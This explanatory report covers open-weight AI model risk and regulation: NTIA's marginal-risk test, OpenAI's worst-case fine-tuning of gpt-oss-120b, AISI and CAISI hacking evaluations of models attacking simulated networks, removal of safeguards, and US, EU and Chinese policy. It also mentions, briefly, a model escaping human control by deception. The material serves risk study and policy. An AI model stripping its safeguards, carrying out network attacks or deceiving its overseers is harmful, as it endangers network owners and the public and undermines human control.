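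Mistral 7B Instruct also came without moderation, but the scammer had more alternatives by September 2023. He could already download the smaller Llama 2 models, which run on similar hardware, and criminals were advertising WormGPT. The added risk was therefore probably small for Mistral 7B too. Parameter count is a poor guide to the danger when a 7-billion-parameter model is good enough for the task.

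### NTIA's three conditions

NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency, used a stricter definition in its 2024 report on open weights. The report covers "dual-use foundation models", the US term for broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters and potentially dangerous abilities. According to NTIA's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

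- It is greater when a dual-use foundation model's weights are public than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from future releases and goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

The same conditions apply to benefits. If a hospital could do a task equally well with an older open-weight model, NTIA would not count that task as a marginal benefit of a new one.

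Llama 2 70B's phishing risk would probably fail the first two conditions, because a hosted chatbot and a 7-billion-parameter model can both write the emails. Mistral 7B is part of the comparison group, so the risk from releasing it can't count as marginal. Excluding small models this way makes less sense when some of them are harmful. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter points out that people use open-weight models well below 10 billion parameters to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. A restriction that covered only larger models would miss these models.

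The conditions are also hard to apply before a release, when a developer has to decide. Most research uses models that are already public. NTIA accepts that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after the model is released.

### Many small steps

The main objection to judging each release by what it adds is that small additions accumulate. Suppose a rule allows any model that raises a beginner's chance of completing some dangerous task by no more than 2 percentage points over the best model already public. If the chance starts at 1%, ten releases can raise it to 21% without anyone breaking the rule.

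The marginal test still makes sense for a single decision. If a model is no more dangerous than one people can already download, withholding it prevents almost no harm and deprives people of its benefits. But every developer in the series can use this argument, and each release makes it easier for the next developer to do so.

NTIA partly accepts the objection. It says that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe, but its three conditions still cover only the risk beyond what is already public. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) go further in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements", and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

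Under that approach, a developer would hold back any model above a fixed level of danger, however little more dangerous it was than the previous one. Below that level, the developer would apply the marginal test. In the example, a limit of 10% would allow four releases and stop the fifth, which would bring the chance to 11%.

An absolute limit needs a fixed baseline. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers models that give beginners meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The limit stays fixed if that extra help is measured against having no AI. If it is measured against the models already available, the limit rises with every release and becomes another marginal test.

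The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, also combines the two approaches. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may release the weights of green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. Concordia AI and Z.AI want lower limits for open-weight models than for closed ones because the developer can't add monitoring later. They cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested it first, then Z.AI offered broader access through its service, and finally it released the weights.

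According to the framework, the acceptable level of danger also depends on a society's defenses. A country where DNA suppliers check their orders can tolerate a more capable biology model than one where they don't. But anyone in the world can download open weights, so a limit that suits a well-defended country may be too high for countries with weaker defenses.

One of the framework's recommendations is open to the accumulation objection. Concordia AI and Z.AI say that models well below the closed frontier need only light measures, such as simplified evaluation. But as the frontier advances, a model well below it may still be dangerous. The framework's fixed "red lines" should catch such a model, but only if the simplified evaluation can detect that the model has crossed one.

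The most practical difficulty is getting everyone to observe the limit. NTIA notes that if other countries do not restrict weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. A developer that stops at the limit while its rivals continue gives up the benefits of its release and only delays the danger, though the delay can still be useful if it gives defenders time to prepare.

### What OpenAI found about gpt-oss-120b

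OpenAI assessed both kinds of risk before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues asked how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a skilled group that had a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. Until then, developers had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests.

OpenAI researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared the biology version with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They compared the hacking version only with o3.

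The altered versions performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High level. In biology, the altered version performed only slightly better than the other open-weight models. In the hacking tests on simulated networks, neither gpt-oss-120b nor o3 completed any attack without hints. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The rival open-weight models did not get the same treatment. With it, they might have matched or beaten gpt-oss-120b, so its small lead in biology probably overstates the risk OpenAI's release added. For the same reason, the models already public were probably more dangerous than their scores suggest.

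Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they judged the added risk by test scores alone, although some models may be easier to run than others. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of gpt-oss-120b need about 65 GB and fit on one 80 GB card, while those of Kimi K2 need about 540 GB. A model that is easier to run can give many more people access to the same ability, even if it scores no higher than its rivals.

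### How far open-weight models lag in hacking

Comparing a release with closed models is another way to judge what it adds. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

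AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, and 19 suited someone with three to ten. Only 8 required more experience, so the results are least certain for the most demanding work. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

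In the second kind of test, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", the model has to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 computers. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. In ten attempts per model, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking. The estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore applies only to the best open-weight model on each test.

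The open-weight models were also much cheaper:

| Cost at the developers' advertised prices | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length attempt on the network | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| Full-length attempt on the network | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

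An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts could partly make up for DeepSeek's lower ability when one success is enough, although repeated failures on a real network would probably attract attention. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its own costs may have been different.

The simulated network had no security staff, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag. Epoch AI's estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models.

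### Kimi K3 and its successor

Later in July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 just before Moonshot released the weights. They used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. Models score points for each stage they reach in turning a flaw into a working attack. CAISI (2026) published most of the figures below, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the closed models' ExploitBench score.

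| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

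The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking than at other work because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, as a US official has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. If this explanation is right, filters on closed models may also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight models. But this is speculation, and any such effect was short-lived.

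AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June, on three new networks with better security. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi completed 3 of 10 attacks on one of the networks and Mythos 5 completed 2 of 10. A difference of one attack is too small to show which model is better. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, but Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since beaten the hardest one AISI has built.

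AISI concludes that open-weight models' lag behind the best closed models has stayed about the same since July, while the models people can download have become better at hacking. This is an example of the accumulation problem, because each new open-weight release looks no worse than the last when compared with the best closed models, but every few months people can download a more dangerous model.

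### What defenders can do with the time

A closed model's developer can give security teams early access to look for flaws before attackers can download an equally capable model. Suppose a closed model finds a serious flaw in a hospital's software in June, the supplier issues a fix in August, and the hospital installs it in September. If an open-weight model that can find the same flaw comes out in November, attackers can no longer use that flaw against the hospital. A hospital that updates its software only once a year, in January, would still be exposed.

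A drop in open-weight models' lag behind closed models from 8 months to 5 matters most to organizations that are slow to install fixes. It matters less for flaws that nobody repairs, since extra months don't help there. The lag protects people only if the safeguards on closed models keep most attackers out. NTIA recommended that the US government track the lag, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

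Defenders are already under strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious software flaws disclosed in October 2026. He reads reports of overworked response teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now repairing software. That view is reasonable as long as they can repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. The disclosures don't show how much open-weight models contributed, since closed models can find flaws too.

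### Does size keep dangerous models out of reach?

Concordia AI and Z.AI expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse the largest open-weight models, because these models are so hard to run and alter. If they are right, a very large model might be safer to release than a smaller one with the same abilities, whereas size thresholds are based on the assumption that larger models are riskier.

Their own framework contains a counterargument. An expert team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people without those skills to download. This gets around the need for expertise but not for hardware, because the altered copy of a model like Kimi K3 is as large as the original.

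Attackers can avoid much of the hardware problem by renting servers. Three servers with eight 80 GB cards each could hold Kimi K3, and at $2 per card per hour they would cost $48 an hour. That is too much for someone who is merely curious, but not for a criminal gang that expects a large ransom. If a model as released doesn't refuse harmful requests, an attacker may not need to rent servers, because he can try to buy access from a hosting company. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

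Still, a hosting company can close an attacker's account. NTIA observes that large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centers, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work. Governments and companies therefore have some control over large models if hosts check what their customers are doing, but they have no such control over a small model on a laptop.

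Small models are also catching up with the largest ones. In 2025 they lagged by 6 to 12 months on general tests, though the gap may be different for hacking. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open-weight models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues. Size may therefore keep the most dangerous abilities of today's largest models off home computers for only about a year. Once those abilities run on home computers, no hosting company will be able to notice an attack or close the attacker's account.

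## How have governments decided which released models to cover?

In 2023 the United States chose which models to cover partly by parameter count, while the European Union uses training compute. Since 2025, US officials have turned to classified hacking tests and a model's country of origin.

### The US definition of 2023

President Biden signed the order containing the US definition on 30 October 2023, about a month after Mistral 7B came out. Under the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a dual-use foundation model is one that meets five conditions:

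1. Its developer trained it on broad data, and not only on, say, chess games.
2. It generally learns by self-supervision, which means that the training data itself supplies the right answers. Predicting the next token of a document is an example.
3. It has "at least tens of billions of parameters".
4. People can use it in a wide range of contexts.
5. It performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

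The order gives three examples of the fifth condition. A model might escape human control by deception, automatically find and exploit software flaws across many targets, or make it much easier for non-experts to obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model with safeguards still meets the definition, which matters for open weights because users can remove the safeguards.

Llama 2 70B meets the first four conditions, but probably not the fifth. Meta's red-teaming and the MIT hackathon gave no clear evidence that the model made weapons much easier to obtain. But the order sets no test for "high levels of performance" or for how easy a modification has to be, so a cautious lawyer could not have ruled out that the order covered the model.

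Mistral 7B falls outside the definition because it is too small. A model has to meet all five conditions, so one with 7 billion parameters would be excluded even if it were very dangerous.

The size condition is also vague. "Tens of billions" suggests at least 20 billion, but NTIA treated 10 billion as the dividing line, and Llama 2 13B falls between those thresholds. The order leaves open whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only those it uses for each token.

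Developers could still release a model that met the definition. The order told the Commerce Department to make companies report how they trained such models, how they protected the weights and what red-teaming found. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Training Llama 2 70B took less than a hundredth of the general threshold. The much lower threshold for biology suggests that officials already knew a small, specialized model could be dangerous.

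### NTIA's advice

The size condition had more effect on the Commerce Department's study of open weights, which the order had requested, because it set the study's scope. In July 2024, NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting the release of weights or to rule out future restrictions. NTIA also argued that a ban would stop much of the research that could show whether restrictions are justified.

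It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a risk crosses one. For each risk, officials would choose early warning signs and plan a response. For hacking, they might track how far the best closed model gets through a simulated company network, and decide beforehand what score would lead them to consider limits on open-weight models. Closed models make good warning signs because open-weight models usually reach the same level later.

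NTIA calls this delay the "policymaking runway", because restrictions work best before anyone has released a model with the ability they target. Epoch AI estimates that the runway averaged four months in early 2026, which is very little time to write a rule, consult the public and put it into force. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. The US tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 were a step toward the monitoring NTIA had recommended.

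NTIA acknowledged the weakness of the size condition it had inherited. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, is too small to meet the definition but beats Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Some AI tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters, and many image and video generators have fewer than 10 billion. NTIA's *Glossary* adds that AI researchers use the term "foundation model" without any size requirement.

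As an alternative, NTIA listed ten factors for officials to weigh, including a model's training data, its number of users and its performance in tests. These factors describe danger better than a parameter count does, but they set no clear threshold, so a developer could not tell before spending millions on training whether a rule would apply.

### Parameters, compute or tests

Governments have used three kinds of threshold, and each has different weaknesses.

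| Threshold | Who can measure it | How a developer could stay below it | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Anyone with the file | Train a smaller model for longer | Within months |
| Training compute | The developer, and outsiders if it publishes the details | Distill a larger model, or have the model reason for longer | Within a few years |
| Tested capability | Skilled testers with access to the model | Test the model badly | Slowly, if testers keep writing harder tests |

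Parameter count is the easiest measure to determine, but it became a poor guide to capability within six months of the order, when Llama 3 8B came out.

Training compute is a better measure because it also reflects the amount of training text. But outsiders can't apply a compute threshold to a model such as Mistral 7B, whose developer keeps the number of training tokens secret. Compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. For example, gpt-oss-20b outperforms Llama 2 70B, though it was trained with less compute.

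Tests come closest to measuring a model's danger, but they are expensive and easy to do badly. A developer that wants a low score can give the model poor tools or too little time. Even a test done in good faith can miss what an open-weight model will do after someone fine-tunes it, so OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible before testing it.

A government can use a simple measure to decide which models to test more thoroughly. NTIA recommended using compute for this first step. The danger is that a small but harmful model is never tested thoroughly.

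The next table applies the 2023 size condition and the lowest EU compute line, 10²³ FLOP, to some open-weight models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tens of billions of parameters? | More than 10²³ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | No | No |
| Mistral 7B | Undisclosed | No | Only if trained on more than about 2.3 trillion tokens |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unclear | Yes |
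| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |

None of these models used enough training compute to reach the EU's threshold for "systemic risk" (10²⁵ FLOP) or the threshold in the US order (10²⁶ FLOP). Llama 2 70B would have needed about 12 times its training compute to reach the EU threshold and about 119 times to reach the US one.

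### The EU's general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models. These are models that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes) suggests that a model with "at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data is general enough to qualify. Mistral 7B would easily meet that description.

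The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replaced this rough size with a compute threshold. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. It chose that figure because it is typical of the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of text. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

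Under the new measure, one of the Commission's own examples passes the line with only 600 million parameters, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Llama 2 7B has more than ten times as many parameters but falls just short. Developers may also estimate compute from chip-hours. With the chip speed and 50% utilization that the Commission assumes in another example, Llama 2 7B's 184,320 chip-hours come to 9.95 × 10²² FLOP, and a slightly higher utilization would put it over the line. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% and allows exceptions in both directions, so a model close to the line may or may not be covered.

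Developers of general-purpose models have five main duties:

- Keep technical documentation for the authorities.
- Give information to companies that build the model into their products.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training content.
- Appoint a representative in the EU, if they are based elsewhere.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could affect the whole EU market. Its developer must also test the model for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which allows it to cover small but very capable ones.

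Distillation makes it easier to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model. By the usual formula, a model the size of Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer would reach 10²⁵ FLOP only after about 56 trillion training tokens, however much compute was used to train its teacher.

People who adapt a model rarely take on these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they count as its provider only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Meditron-70B's medical training used about 2.5%, well below that threshold.

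### Which licenses count as open source in the EU

The AI Act waives three of the five duties for open-source models without systemic risk: providing technical documentation, giving information to other companies and appointing an EU representative. Developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because releasing the weights does not reveal either.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The license must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The Commission lists restrictions that disqualify a license, including a requirement for extra licensing when a product has more than a certain number of monthly users. This closely matches Meta's 700-million-user rule, so Llama 2 does not qualify, even though the rule affects only a few giant companies.

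Meta's download form may also be a problem because it asks people for their contact details, and the Commission treats a demand for personal data as a kind of payment unless the data serves only the model's security. The ban on training other models with Llama 2's output would probably fail the Commission's test too, since it restricts use for a commercial reason.

Meta's acceptable use policy might be permissible, though, because the Commission allows specific, proportionate and non-discriminatory limits on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. The Open Source Initiative rejects such limits, so the Commission's definition of open source is looser than the standard one on this point.

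Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer both meet the licensing test because they use the Apache 2.0 license. A company may still sell optional services alongside a free model. Kimi K3's license probably fails the test because it requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement.

Under the exemption, a Chinese developer that uses a true open-source license, as Z.ai did for GLM 5.2, needs no representative in Europe unless its model carries systemic risk. European officials may therefore have nobody nearby to question or fine.

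According to the Commission's guidelines, the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, including Llama 2, into compliance. If Mistral 7B took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, Mistral AI will have to summarize the training content it has kept private since 2023.

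### US policy since January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its "tens of billions" definition, on 20 January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged American companies to release open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release each one.

The administration addressed dangerous models again in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order creates a category of "covered frontier models" but doesn't define it. Instead, the order directs security agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability by 1 August and use them to decide which models belong in the category, so tested capability replaces size as the criterion.

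Developers may volunteer such a model for government review. Officials then have 30 days to examine it before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. For an open-weight model, this could be the last chance to find a serious problem before the developer releases the weights.

Developers can decline to take part in the scheme, and the Congressional Research Service warns that its criteria may be too narrow or its review too short. Because the tests cover hacking, they could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but very helpful with biological weapons. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train for them, but it also prevents developers from checking in advance whether their model is covered.

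The government has more power over hosted models than over open-weight ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A similar order would restrict an open-weight model much less, because it would not affect existing copies.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. According to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, US officials looked for ways to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. They discussed public warnings about security and limits on government purchases. The Commerce Department had also considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organizations.

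Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is already on the list, yet Americans can still download its GLM models. This gives reason to doubt ChinaTechNews's report that a listing would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology. The list mainly controls what US companies send to a listed organization, so it does little to stop people from downloading a publicly available model.

The chip maker Nvidia led the opposition. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called models such as Kimi "excellent" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*, 2026). Two days later he shared an open letter against restrictions on open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies among the first signatories, including Microsoft and Palantir. Google, Meta, OpenAI and dozens more soon joined them, according to Axios (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*,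 2026).

The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. In a passage quoted by Willison, they also defended distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation. They were replying there to US officials who accuse Chinese laboratories of training their models on the output of American ones.

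Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But it also opposed a ban. In a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Stopping American companies from using that government's public models would not help, because it could keep its best model secret.

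His second fear is that someone will use a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. He considers open-weight models riskier than closed ones, wherever they come from, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But a ban on business use would miss terrorists and criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American companies.

Anthropic proposed three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology an attacker might need only a capable model and common materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The laboratory trial with novices gives some reason to be cautious about this argument, but it didn't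 test skilled attackers or the newest models.

Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and it has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which makes open-weight models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Closed laboratories gain if rules make their free competitors less attractive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, worries that more scrutiny could protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI nevertheless signed the letter within days. These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims against independent tests, though they don't show that any argument is wrong.

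Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times said a US ban on Chinese AI models would expose American weakness and would not stop China's progress (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

### The case for restrictions

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. In November 2026, they made the fullest argument against relying on these models.

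The committees compare Chinese models with the telecommunications equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees expect models to be even harder to remove, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. They also fear that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

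The committees' third concern is hacking. They write that people can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks.

These concerns call for different remedies. A rule that stopped American companies from using Chinese models would reduce dependence on them and protect customers from any hidden flaws. It would not prevent attacks like the one in South Korea, because a criminal abroad could still download the same models. Amodei's objection therefore seems right about misuse. The committees have a stronger case on dependence, although a company can keep running a model it has already downloaded.

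Airbnb, one of the companies the committees investigated, told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved US providers, which keeps its data separate. This addresses the worry about sending customer data to China but not the worry about hidden flaws, because the weights are the same wherever they run. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, made a similar point in ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

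The plan in that report would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Its supporters hope publicity will discourage use without a ban. As of 18 November, it was unclear whether the plan would go ahead, and the government had not banned Chinese open-weight models.

### What Congress has proposed

Several proposals would restrict what the government itself uses. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced in October 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. Zhou points out that this could shut an American software company out of federal sales because its product contains such a model. Agencies would have exceptions for security research and law enforcement.

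The Senate's draft defense bill for 2027 would bar the Defense Department from using models from a list of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. The ban would also cover derivatives made by fine-tuning, distilling, quantizing or merging those models. The bill was not yet law when Zhou described it in October.

The rule on derivatives would be hard to apply. A quantized copy of Kimi K3 is easy to recognize, but a version of Llama fine-tuned on DeepSeek's answers is an American model trained on a Chinese model's output. Those answers are ordinary text and may not show where they came from. Well-known products can raise the question too, since the coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. The government has also had trouble with its own tools. According to ChinaTechNews, a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search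 proposed regulations.

The House committees recommend similar limits. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists proposals to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure, and to require companies to disclose the AI components in their products. The committees also want an American open-weight program because they found that US developers offer no competitive alternative at the price customers want. Another bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

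All these measures select models by origin, with no minimum size, compute or ability. The defense bill would cover a tiny Alibaba model that sorts email but not Llama 2 70B or Mistral 7B, because their developers are American and French. Selecting by origin makes sense if the aim is to avoid dependence on China, but it is a poor way to judge danger, since a US or French model with the same abilities would help an attacker just as much.

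Some proposals focus on testing instead. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. Such a rule would affect open-weight models more than closed ones, because a closed model's developer can still fix problems after release.

### Export controls and free speech

The US government would need a legal basis to stop American developers from publishing weights. NTIA suggested that export law might provide one, but US export rules have mostly exempted published information. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, again with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

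Chip controls instead limit how much compute a Chinese developer can use for training, whatever it does with the weights afterward. Amodei expects them to be the most effective measure, but he concedes that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones.

The First Amendment could also limit restrictions, because publishing weights may count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects the source code of encryption software, since programmers use code to exchange ideas. Supporters of open weights can argue that researchers learn from weights in the same way. The government could reply that people don't read a model's 70 billion weights, and that the main purpose of weights is to make a machine work.

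Even if courts treated weights as speech, the government could restrict them for a strong enough reason. A limit based on tested hacking ability would probably be easier to defend than one based on a model's political views, because it targets what the model can do rather than the ideas it expresses. Limits on the government's own purchases raise fewer constitutional problems. NTIA called for a constitutional analysis before any restriction but did not try to settle the question.

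### China's own policy

The Chinese government has supported open weights as a way to gain influence. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes China's State Council, or cabinet, as wanting an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with products that customers find hard to switch away from.

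The Chinese government's interests may change as the models improve. A model that helps foreign companies can also help foreign hackers attack Chinese targets, and a government that believes it has a lead may not want to give that lead away. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought the rules might soon change. China proposed its export controls on AI technologies three months later.

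If China did stop new releases, American companies would have less reason to adopt its models, which is what the House committees want. Companies that already depend on them would get no more updates.
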